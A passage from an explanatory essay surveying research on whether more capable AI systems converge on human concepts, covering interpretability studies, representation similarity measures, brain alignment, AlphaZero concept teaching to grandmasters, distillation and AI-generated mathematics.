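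Both dictionaries described a single model, so the mismatch can't come from a difference between models. If 70 per cent of a large model's features have no match in a small model, this is no evidence of a concept gap, since two dictionaries of the large model would match no better. A match is more informative than a failure to match. Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models*, paired features that were active on the same text in different models, including models of different sizes, and found that the paired features were arranged in significantly similar ways. This is good evidence that models share many features, but little evidence about the features without a good partner.

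Researchers can avoid the dictionaries by choosing the concepts themselves. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues looked for more than 100 features, such as whether a text is in French, in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained simple classifiers to detect each feature from a handful of neurons, the individual units of the network. Some features took much the same form at every size. Others gained a dedicated neuron only in larger models, or split into several finer features as the models grew. If a small model had the concept "long sickness" and a large one had separate features for several strains, the concept gap would appear as this kind of split. But this method can find only concepts that people already have, so it would miss any that only the large model has.

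### Modular addition

With small networks trained on arithmetic, researchers can try to work out the network's whole method, not just compare features. One such task is addition modulo 59, in which the numbers run from 0 to 58 and then start again, like hours on a clock, so 58 + 3 = 2. Networks that learn this task usually represent the 59 numbers as points on one or more circles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that the networks used these circles in two different ways.

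A network that uses the "clock" method adds the angles of the two numbers by multiplying their coordinates, following the formula cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. A network that uses the "pizza" method takes the point halfway between the two numbers and uses its direction from the centre, which doesn't require that multiplication. The halfway points for 0 and 10, 1 and 9, and 2 and 8 all lie on the same line through the centre, so the line identifies the sum as 10.

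The pizza method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The point halfway between 0 and 29 is less than 3 per cent of the way from the centre to the edge, which makes its direction hard to read. The network can get round this by using a second circle with steps twice as long, where 0 and 29 are almost next to each other and the halfway point is close to the edge. Zhong and colleagues found that small changes to a network's design or initial weights could switch it from one method to the other, and that some networks used both at once. Networks can learn different methods even for a task this simple, so convergence on harder tasks looks less certain.

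McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) disagreed in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, arguing that the clock and the pizza are versions of one scheme. Each neuron responds to numbers in roughly one part of one circle, which gives a rough clue about the answer, and the network combines clues from several circles until only one number fits. They compare this to the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a few remainders can identify a number. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5.

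Both papers can be right about the networks they studied, because they describe those networks at different levels of detail. The shared scheme is enough to explain what the networks compute and roughly how, but predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong may require knowing whether it multiplies or averages. A claim that two agents share a concept likewise needs to specify how much detail has to match. These networks all learned the same small task, so they provide little evidence about agents of different capability.

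### What a score can show about a missing concept

A high similarity score doesn't rule out a concept gap. Suppose a strong network represents each patient by 100 independent features of equal size, one of which is the strain of bacteria, and a weak network represents only the other 99. Their similarity score (CKA) is about 0.995. But if the strong network's goal is to eliminate strain B, the weak network lacks the only feature that matters for that goal.

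A low score doesn't prove a gap either. Suppose both networks have all 100 features, but in one network a single feature is ten times as large as the others. Their CKA is about 0.20, even though rescaling that one feature would translate between them.

Real measurements have a similar limitation. *Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025) compared scores for images paired with correct captions, unrelated captions, and captions that were wrong only in some detail. The usual measures clearly separated the unrelated captions from the correct ones, but gave the slightly wrong captions almost the same scores as the correct ones. A concept gap between a novice and an expert often consists of a detail like this.

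In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) take up a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about minds, which is how to determine what a representation is about. If a brain state occurs when a person sees a dog, and also when they see a horse in poor light, the correlation alone doesn't settle whether the state represents dogs or things that look like dogs. Two networks could therefore have closely matching states without anyone knowing what either network's states represent. Landau and Keren argue that what a state represents depends on how the rest of the system uses it. A feature in the neighbour's head that is active for every long cough would match the doctor's concept of strain B on nearly all patients, but the neighbour would use it to predict how long people cough and never to look for healthy carriers.

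A more direct test would start from one concept that the strong network uses. A researcher could train a simple classifier to detect that concept from the weak network's activity, using cases where the concept and its usual correlates don't occur together, such as carriers without a cough. If the classifier fails, the weak network probably doesn't represent the concept in any easily usable form. If it succeeds, the information is there, but the classifier, rather than the network, may have combined it into the concept. To find out whether the network has the concept, the researcher would have to alter the activity that the classifier relies on and see whether the network's own predictions change to match.

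## Do a system's concepts stay close to human ones as it improves?

As networks get stronger, they could become more like one another but less like people. To test this, researchers have compared networks with human judgements and with recordings from human and monkey brains. Much of this work bears on a conjecture by Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks. He sketched a curve of how easy models are to understand as they grow stronger. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, described the curve in a 2019 post, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, and said he was giving his own interpretation of Olah's views.

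### Olah's curve

The simplest models are easy to understand. In a linear regression, each coefficient shows how much one input changes the prediction. Somewhat stronger models are harder to understand, and Olah suggested that this is because they are too small to express the concepts they need and rely on confused substitutes. A network that couldn't represent "strain B" might use a mixture of the patient's age, address and length of cough, which predicts fairly well but doesn't match any concept the doctor uses.

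Models can become easier to understand as they get stronger, because they can express the right concepts. Olah found InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, easier to understand than AlexNet, from 2012. He expected this improvement to continue until models reached roughly human ability. He guessed that beyond that point their concepts would stay crisp but become "quite alien". Hubinger thought the difficulty of understanding these models might depend on the overseer, since one with enhanced abilities might still understand them.

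Olah later played down the curve in a comment on *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, explaining that he had drawn it for a talk in about 2017 as a "vague intuition" based on informal observations of image models. A model that recognizes handwritten digits is easy to understand if it has no hidden layer (a layer between input and output) and very hard if it has one. Larger models of this type are perhaps slightly easier, AlexNet is noticeably easier, and InceptionV1 is easier still.

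He also listed other explanations for the confused stretch. Weak models may overfit, learning accidental details of their training data. They may also store more features than they have neurons, so that one neuron responds to several unrelated things. This is called superposition, and a network that does it could have good concepts that are hard to read.

The pattern might also hold only for images. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, pointed out that language models with a single layer are easier to understand than large ones. The post's author wondered whether this still fitted the curve, if the large models of the time were still in the valley. That may be so, but the curve rules out very little unless someone decides in advance where each model belongs on it.

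### Can people tell what a network responds to?

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested the rising stretch more systematically. It covered nine image models, ranging in size from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to a network with 89 million. For each of 767 units in these models, participants saw some images that activated the unit strongly and some that activated it weakly. They then picked which of two new images they thought would activate it more.

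When the examples were natural photographs, people scored about 80 per cent for every model, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. None of the newer models was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, and the most recent designs did slightly worse. The improvement Olah noticed between AlexNet and InceptionV1 did not seem to have continued.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) later found a flaw in this test in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They replaced the strongly activating examples with moderately activating ones that carried almost no information. Participants still scored 60 per cent for one model and 54 per cent for another, because they could often rule out the wrong image by working out what the unit did not respond to. The flaw had therefore raised some models' scores more than others.

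Colin and colleagues instead asked people to click on the part of a new image where a feature would be active, or to describe the feature in words. They extracted the features with sparse autoencoders so that each was more likely to match a single concept. They compared four foundation models, which are trained on broad data for many uses, with two ordinary classifiers. On the clicking test, where chance is 50, the classifier of the same size as the foundation models scored 86, and the foundation models scored between 71 and 80.

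They suggest that foundation models may have developed "superhuman" features, which work well but make little sense to people. But in their results, the features that people found hardest tended to be active across large areas of an image, mixing an object with its surroundings. Such features could be blurred mixtures rather than precise concepts that people lack. DINOv3, whose training encourages features that respond to small areas, scored 80, while its predecessor DINOv2 scored 71. DINOv2 came last on the clicking test, yet people were more confident in their descriptions of its features than of any other model's, so an observer may not notice a concept gap.

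Colin and colleagues conclude that how well a model performs is unrelated to how well people understand it, but six models are too few to establish that. The correlation between classification accuracy and the clicking score was −0.48, which could easily be chance but could also reflect a real decline. All their measures of understanding correlated negatively with both classification and segmentation (dividing an image into objects), but the measures overlap, so they aren't independent evidence.

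### Adversarial examples

A network's concept can match a person's on ordinary images and differ on others. A picture of an apple, altered so that a classifier labels it a toaster, is an adversarial example. In a common test, the attacker may change each colour value, which ranges from 0 to 255, by at most 8.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, argue that a network trained on labelled pictures learns only an approximation of how humans classify. The network classifies most pictures as people do, but an attacker can search for the exceptions. They also note that an attack on one network often works on others but has no comparable effect on people. Networks therefore share some of their differences from people, as one would expect if AI systems converged with one another but not with humans.

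These exceptions matter for goals because an agent that pursues a goal searches for extreme cases. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* points out that even changing a picture to get the highest possible "apple" score from an ordinary classifier leads away from what people would call an apple.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan designed their multi-resolution classifier to reduce the mismatch by imitating human vision. They added noise and small shifts to the copies of each image, because the eye sees an object at different distances and while moving. The classifier also combines predictions from several layers, because an attack that changes the final label from "dog" to "car" usually leaves the intermediate layers' activity mostly dog-like. They reported that, under attack, the classifier was 72 per cent accurate on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and 48 per cent accurate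 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. They proposed that if attacks on a model produce changes that make sense to people, as attacks on theirs usually did, the model will generally be hard to fool.

*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) showed that the earlier attacks had been too weak. An attacker usually follows the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the image most affect the output. The classifier's random noise and its rule for combining layers made the gradient misleading. Zhang and colleagues instead attacked a version of the classifier that averaged the layers, and they repeated the gradient calculation to cancel out the noise. They then gave the altered images to the real classifier.

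Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 11 per cent, from 62 per cent under the standard attack, and its accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell to 14 per cent, from 48 per cent. These figures come from a corrected report, because Fort found a bug in the first version that let the attacker make larger changes than the rules permitted. Some, but not all, of the successful changes made sense to people.

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* uses these classifiers as evidence, and the re-evaluation weakens its case. The design did make many attacks easier to interpret, but a better search still found plenty of images that the classifier and people would label differently.

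### Comparisons with brains and human judgements

For several years, better image classifiers were also better models of the primate visual system. To test how well a network models the visual system, researchers show the same images to the network and a monkey. They fit a formula that predicts the responses of the monkey's neurons from the network's activity, then check its predictions on new images. The neurons are usually in the inferotemporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects.

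*Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) found that the trend had reversed. When 135 networks were tested against recordings of neurons in two monkeys, the more accurate classifiers tended to predict the neurons less well. The neurons responded strongly to faces, other objects and the context around faces, but in one of the most accurate networks, the units that fitted them best responded strongly to the background.

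Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, placed the turning point at about 70 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 image categories. Networks at that level explained about half the variation in the neurons' responses, and more accurate ones explained less.

The 2025 paper also compared networks with people. Participants marked the parts of a picture that helped them recognise the object, and the researchers worked out which parts most affected each network's decision. The closest network accounted for about half of the variation in what people marked. The match dropped sharply for more accurate networks, which relied more on background textures and even on labels in the picture.

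Greater accuracy doesn't have to cause this divergence. In the 2023 paper, researchers trained six networks with an extra penalty for relying on different parts of an image than people do. These networks predicted the activity of the monkeys' neurons significantly better than the best ordinary network. The usual training methods and data therefore seem to explain more of the mismatch than the networks' designs do.

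Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, found a plateau instead of a decline. They trained more than 600 networks under controlled conditions, whereas Linsley and his co-authors had mostly compared networks that other people had trained in many different ways. The decline may therefore come from newer data and training methods, not from size alone. Similarity to the visual brain levelled off at about 0.48, where 1 is the highest possible score. Similarity in behaviour, measured by which objects the networks and primates confused with one another, kept rising:

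similarity = 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06)

Here C is the computation used in training, in units of 10^13 operations. The formula approaches perfect agreement so slowly that halving the remaining disagreement would take about 2^(1/0.06), or roughly 100,000, times as much computation. Networks can thus make increasingly human-like mistakes without becoming internally more similar to the brain.

Brain scores are also a crude measure of shared concepts. Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, found cases where networks with random weights predicted human brain responses about as accurately as trained networks, though they recovered different parts of the responses. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) reports that several networks with very different designs and training matched the human visual cortex about equally well. Comparing which parts of a picture people and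 networks use doesn't have this weakness, so it is better evidence that accurate networks have become less like people.

Similarity judgements reflect concepts more directly than brain scans do. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) introduced a set of human judgements called Levels, which Colin and colleagues later used alongside two other sets. Some of the judgements are fine-grained, such as how similar two species of butterfly look, and others are coarse, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. The six networks matched people less well on the coarse judgements. The better a network matched people on these, the easier people usually found its features to understand, with a correlation of about 0.84 on one dataset. Matching people on fine visual detail was not clearly related to how easy the features were to understand.

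Colin and colleagues also cite earlier work in which networks with more human-like representations did better on a wide range of tasks. Human-like representations may therefore be compatible with high ability, at least in vision. But one comparison isn't enough to show that a model's concepts are human-like in general. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) found that a vision model can group shapes as people do in one task and differ sharply from them in another.

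### Language models and human categories

Most comparisons between language models and brains use functional MRI, which measures changes in blood flow as a sign of brain activity. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 such studies and concluded that similarity to the brain tends to increase with a model's size and performance. For example, Antonello and colleagues found that each doubling of model size improved predictions of brain activity by about the same amount.

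Two other results in the review weaken this conclusion. Larger models have longer vectors, which give a formula more numbers to predict brain activity from, whether or not the model has learned anything. When Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same shape, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Hosseini and colleagues found that 100 million words of training were enough for nearly the best match to the brain. Models trained on billions of words predicted text better but were no more similar to the brain. Language models may therefore gain most of their similarity to the brain early in training, and the review reports no clear evidence that they later lose it.

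*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer et al., 2025) compared how more than 40 language models group words with human categories. It used 1,049 items, such as "robin" and "chair", that people in studies from the 1970s had rated as members of 34 categories. The researchers used k-means, a standard clustering method, to group each model's vectors for these words into the same number of categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored about 0.55 at their best layer. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60 and matched or beat models 100 times larger.

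The models matched people less well within categories. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, but in most models, a word's closeness to its category name correlated below 0.2 with human ratings of typicality. This test measured the models' vectors, so a model might still give the human answer if asked which bird was more typical.

Shani and colleagues also measured how people and models trade brevity against detail. Their score for a set of categories, where lower is better, is:

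L = I(X;C) + β × D

I(X;C) measures, in bits, how much knowing an item's category narrows down which item it is. With eight items, two categories of four give one bit, and four categories of two give two bits. D is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its category, and β sets how much D counts. Adding categories raises I(X;C) but usually lowers D.

The models' own clusters always scored better than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress more aggressively, while people keep distinctions that help them reason flexibly. But the score favours the models because it measures distances between their own vectors, and k-means chooses clusters that keep those distances small. Human categories might do as well if the distances came from human judgements. The typicality result is more informative because it suggests that the models'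 vectors leave out distinctions that people make, which would be a concept gap on the models' side.

### Concepts that a model can put into words

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced the Jacobian lens, a way to look for concepts in a model's activity without first choosing a list of them. The lens estimates how a pattern of activity affects the words the model later produces, averaged over many contexts. Bownds (2026), in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, explains that it picks out concepts the model is "poised to verbalize".

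Gurnee and colleagues compare these representations to the global workspace proposed in a theory of the human brain. In this theory, a small part of the brain's activity is available for speech and deliberate reasoning, while most processing stays automatic. In their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe the model's proposed workspace as lying in a band of its intermediate layers.

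If this is right, people can read some of a model's concepts as words, but much of its processing can't be read this way. That processing isn't necessarily alien. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of the circuits in a reader's brain that adjust posture and turn lines and curves into words. People can't report that activity either, and it may not involve anything they would call a concept. Some of a model's unreadable processing could likewise be routine work on grammar or spelling.

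The lens is also poorly suited to finding alien concepts, because it identifies activity by its effect on words. A useful concept with no word for it might go unnoticed or appear as a mixture of familiar words. Even when a model can put a concept into words, the listener may lack that concept, as when the doctor says "strain B" to the neighbour. Researchers could test the last stretch of Olah's curve by applying the lens to models of increasing ability and checking whether more capable models rely more on processing that has no description in words.

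### Which parts of the curve have evidence?

Some evidence from vision models supports the early stretch of confused concepts. It includes Olah's own observations and the finding that weak vision models resemble one another less than strong ones do, as expected if each weak model relies on its own makeshift concepts. But nobody has ruled out superposition as the explanation, and the clarity of very small language models suggests that not all models go through this stretch.

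There is better evidence that concepts become more human-like as systems improve, but the result depends on the measure. Image classifiers became more like the primate brain until they reached moderate accuracy, but their mistakes have continued to become more human-like. Their internal features have not become easier to understand since GoogLeNet. For language models, size seems to matter less than design and training.

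The final decline is partly real in vision, since the most accurate classifiers rely on different parts of a picture from the ones people use. But people already have the concepts of a background texture and a watermark, even though they don't use them to recognise a dog. A person who knew which cues the classifier used could understand its decision, so this divergence isn't the concept gap that Olah predicted.

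His prediction requires systems that clearly exceed human ability by using concepts that people lack. Most of the studies here compare image classifiers near human accuracy or language models much weaker than today's strongest. A system's ability relative to people also varies by subject, so its concepts could be familiar in one field and alien in another. Chess and Go programs offer a clearer test, because they beat every human player at a task with an undisputed measure of success.

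## Can a weaker learner be taught a stronger system's concepts?

AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess, beats the best human players without having seen a human game. If it uses concepts that people lack, researchers can try to teach those concepts to chess players and count how often the players then find better moves. For a given position, AlphaZero's neural network assigns a probability to each possible next move and estimates who will win. Its search uses the network to explore possible continuations before choosing a move.

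### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, first looked for concepts that people already have. They took many from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose programmers had written formulas for concepts such as king safety and piece mobility. They added 116 of their own, such as whether a player has two bishops.

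For each concept, they fitted a linear formula that predicts its value from the activity of one layer of the network. They used positions from human games and set aside 30,000 of them to test the formula. Repeating this for every layer and at many stages of training showed where and when each concept appeared. The score, r², is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

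Many concepts were hard to detect in AlphaZero until about 32,000 of its million training steps, then became much easier to detect. By 64,000 steps, according to the 2021 preprint by McGrath and colleagues, activity halfway through the network predicted Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position with an r² above 0.75. AlphaZero also came to give the pieces roughly the values found in chess books, and it learned these before king safety and mobility. This is good evidence that a learner with no human data can arrive at human concepts, at least in a game it plays by the same rules as people.

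The human concepts didn't account for everything in the network. Most became easier to detect up to about the tenth of 20 layers and no easier after that, and McGrath and colleagues concluded that their list covered only the earlier layers. They also split the network's activity into components without using any list of concepts, and most components in later layers "remain unexplained".

No single number gives the share of AlphaZero's play that human concepts explain. An r² of 0.75 measures how well the network's activity predicts a score based on a human concept. It doesn't mean that human concepts explain three quarters of the play, because the network could also contain a great deal that the score doesn't capture.

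A few concepts became harder to detect as AlphaZero improved. After about 100,000 training steps, linear formulas applied to the later layers became less accurate at predicting Stockfish's score for material (the value of the pieces on the board). This fits the last stretch of Olah's curve, in which strong systems move away from human concepts. But the network may instead have used the information in earlier layers and then dropped it, or stored it in a form that a linear formula can't capture.

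### Extracting concepts that people may lack

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that no human has listed. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that one agent can pass to another to help it with a task. They assume that a vector v can represent each concept, and that the inner product of v with the network's activity measures how strongly the concept is present.

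Since they had no labels for unknown concepts, they used AlphaZero's search to find them. In any position, the search settles on one line of play and rejects others. If AlphaZero prefers a line because it increases some concept, then that concept should be more present along the chosen line than along a rejected one:

v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every step t

Here z⁺(t) is the network's activity after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻(t) is its activity after t moves of the rejected line. For plans that work by preventing something, the inequality is reversed. A rejected line can branch off at any move, so one position supplies many such inequalities. Many vectors may satisfy them all, and the method favours those with few non-zero entries.

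Schut and colleagues' 2023 preprint tested the method on concepts that people had already labelled. For a set of strategic themes, the conditions held in 92 per cent of unseen cases at the layer they mainly studied. Adding a theme's vector to the network's activity could also make AlphaZero better at puzzles on that theme. This suggests that AlphaZero uses these vectors to choose moves, which a correlation alone could not show.

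To find advanced concepts, the researchers used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. They then measured novelty by running 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network. At layer 19, the network's activity varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. The two sets of positions were about equally varied, so AlphaZero's games seemed to contain something that the human games lacked.

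To score one concept, they tried to rebuild its vector from the main directions in each set of games:

novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

A concept passed only if its score was positive no matter how many directions were used. But the score compares positions that arise in play and doesn't measure what players know. If grandmasters understood an idea but thought it unsound, positions that called for it would be rare in their games, and the idea could pass as new.

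### The teachability filter

Before involving any people, Schut and colleagues checked whether a weaker network could learn each concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, saved during training. For each concept, they chose the latest version that agreed with the finished AlphaZero on the best move in fewer than 20 per cent of the positions illustrating that concept. They trained the student to match the finished AlphaZero's move probabilities in some of those positions, then tested it on the rest.

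The researchers also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, because any lesson from a stronger player might help. Students trained on positions chosen to teach a concept improved much more on that concept. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, they reached a level that took AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play. As with the parity example, learning the concept from a teacher took far less work than discovering it.

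This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts, and the novelty test removed 27.1 per cent of the rest, leaving 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates. The human study therefore can't show that all of AlphaZero's concepts are teachable, because the researchers had already discarded those that another learner had failed to learn.

The 97.6 per cent of candidates that were excluded are not necessarily unteachable concepts. Schut and colleagues link the figure to their rule for choosing a student, so some candidates may have been excluded because no saved version of AlphaZero was weak enough on them to serve as the student. Others may not have been concepts, since some vectors applied only to a single position.

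The student was also unusually well suited to learning from its teacher, because it had the same design and size and lacked only the later training. The filter could therefore pass a concept that needs more memory than a person has, or reject one that a person would find easy.

### What four grandmasters learned

The pupils in the human study were Vladimir Kramnik, Gukesh Dommaraju, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, four of the strongest chess players in the world. Each first tried four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

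| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25 per cent) to 24 out of 51 (47 per cent). Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. The 13 changes are whole numbers, with eight rises, two falls and a total of 11, so their standard error must be at least 0.32 if calculated in the usual way. The gain is still up to 2.7 times the corrected standard error, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation, but the evidence is weaker than the published figure suggests.

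The grandmasters might also have improved because seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's surprising moves made them look harder for such moves, rather than because they learned the concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that players at this level always look for surprising moves. Unlike the student networks, the grandmasters had no comparison group that studied random positions. Adding a few players who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games would have helped to separate the two explanations.

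### Learning a concept or copying a move

In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The detour takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakens the black king. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better position, a sacrifice that would lose without the pawn's advance.

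A player who had learned the concept, and not just copied the move to g5 in similar-looking positions, would know when the detour achieves nothing and the bishop should go straight to e3. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four new ones afterwards. Since the new positions were different, memory of the old moves can't explain the improvement.

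Counting matching moves can still overstate or understate what a player understands. Before the lesson on another concept, a grandmaster got the point for choosing the same pawn move as AlphaZero but missed the queen move that made the plan work. In a later puzzle on that concept, the same player considered AlphaZero's move and rejected it because Black could try to keep an extra pawn. The player had earned the first point for an idea they only partly understood. Conversely, the 2023 preprint by Schut and colleagues reports that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments after the lesson but played something else.

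A better test would pair positions that look alike but call for different moves, so that players couldn't succeed by copying or by simply favoring surprising moves. The preprint also suggests letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero to help them learn why it had rejected their plans.

Copying can also pass on preferences that have little to do with understanding. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times and compared its replies to the Ruy Lopez, a common opening. Two of the networks gave one reply a probability above 85 per cent, and the other two gave a different reply about 90 per cent. Many experts consider the replies equally good. A pupil who copied one network would pick up a strong preference that an equally well-trained network doesn't share. But the values of the pieces were much the same each time, so they are a better candidate for a concept that any strong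 player needs.

It is also unclear how new the grandmasters' lessons were. They often combined familiar ideas, such as weakening the king's defences and sacrificing a piece, in ways that break the usual rules of good play. Schut and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in which concepts it treats as relevant to a position. For example, it gives less weight to material and more to space. If so, the grandmasters already knew all the concepts they needed and only had to learn when to apply them. Teaching a concept that depends on several others unknown to humans would be a much harder test.

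Even the researchers found it difficult to say exactly what the puzzles for a single concept had in common, so the grandmasters may have learned to predict AlphaZero's moves and use its plans without being able to state the concept behind them. That might be enough for a weaker agent to judge a stronger agent's plans in familiar positions, but in an unusual position the weaker agent would have no definition to check the plan against.

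### Go players after AlphaGo

Go offers evidence from a whole profession, because its players can now study with programs stronger than they are. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, and its 37th move in the second game astonished both Lee and the commentators.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021, using a superhuman program to evaluate the moves. They found that players' decisions became significantly better after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more moves not previously played in the same situation, and these new moves became associated with better decisions. The researchers suggest that the programs prompted players to give up traditional strategies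 and explore.

This shows that the best human players had not reached a fixed limit, but it is weaker evidence that they learned the programs' concepts. Someone who memorised a program's usual openings would play moves new to the human record, and another program would probably rate those moves highly. The player would have improved, but by copying. The evidence for learned concepts would be stronger if players also improved late in the game, in positions too varied for anyone to have prepared.

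The study has no comparison group of professionals without access to the programs, and Shin and colleagues say only that exploration "may have" improved decisions. Still, the improvement appeared in real games over several years, whereas the chess study tested four people on a few dozen puzzles each.

### When the teacher is too strong

Engineers often train a small neural network (the student) to match the probabilities that a larger one (the teacher) gives to each possible output. This technique is called distillation. The teachability filter used it with a few chess positions.

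A better teacher produces a better student only up to a point. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) gives a formula for a student's loss, which measures how badly it predicts. The loss depends on the student's size, the amount of data it learns from and the teacher's own loss. A student with unlimited size and data would match any teacher, but with a limited student, making the teacher more capable eventually makes the student worse. This effect is known as the capacity gap.

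For example, suppose a teacher has a loss of 2.4 and its student's loss is 0.2 higher, at 2.6. A better teacher has a loss of 2.2, but its behaviour is so much harder to imitate that the student's loss is 0.5 higher, at 2.7. The student would have done better with the weaker teacher.

Whether a teacher is too good depends on the student. The formula compares the teacher's loss with the loss the student would have reached by learning from the data alone. A student that learns well by itself can therefore benefit from a stronger teacher than a poor learner can.

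*Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) proposes a simpler rule, that the best teacher has about 2.5 times as many parameters as the student. This held in two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia. However, each student began as a copy of its teacher with some parameters removed. Copies of larger teachers had to lose a larger share of their parameters to reach the same size, which may partly explain why teachers above that ratio worked less well.

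Despite the capacity gap, a weak learner may still be able to acquire a particular concept from a much stronger system. Distillation trains the learner to imitate everything the teacher does, while a lesson can focus on one idea, such as the ten positions in the parity example. A strong teacher may therefore teach better by selecting what to leave out than by showing the learner its full behaviour.

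The psychologist Lev Vygotsky described a similar idea in human teaching, a zone of tasks that learners can't yet do alone but can do with help. Schut and colleagues chose top grandmasters partly because AlphaZero's concepts might fall within their zone. The study doesn't show what a club player would have learned from the same puzzles. Such a player might copy the queen sacrifices without being able to tell a sound one from a blunder, and lose more games as a result.

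### Mathematics from an unreleased model

Mathematicians may now face a similar problem without a prepared lesson. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it has not released, after giving the model about 4,000 problems. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts form 372 families of related results, and OpenAI included summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of them.

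Early reactions suggest that experts can see a result's importance before they have absorbed its proof. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that a human who had proved the result on the Riemann hypothesis would receive an "instant Fields Medal", according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. People had posed these problems in their own terms, so they could understand the model's claimed results even if its methods were unfamiliar.

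Following the proofs can be harder. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) reports that a senior colleague of the writer tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it "straight into the bin". This is a second-hand account of one paper, and the trouble may have been bad writing. It doesn't show that the proof used a new concept, let alone one that mathematicians can't learn.

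Some of the proofs are also available in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean version. It also reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day, after someone found a sign error, and revised 14 others. A Lean proof has to define every notion it uses, including any new concept. But a reader could trust the computer's check and follow each definition without seeing why anyone would introduce the concept or where else it might help.

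OpenAI says it will fund workshops on understanding the major results. If the proofs contain new ideas, the workshops could test whether mathematicians can learn them, much as the chess study did, by asking those who have studied a proof to solve a related problem without the model's help.

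## Would a more capable agent's goals be framed in concepts that others lack?

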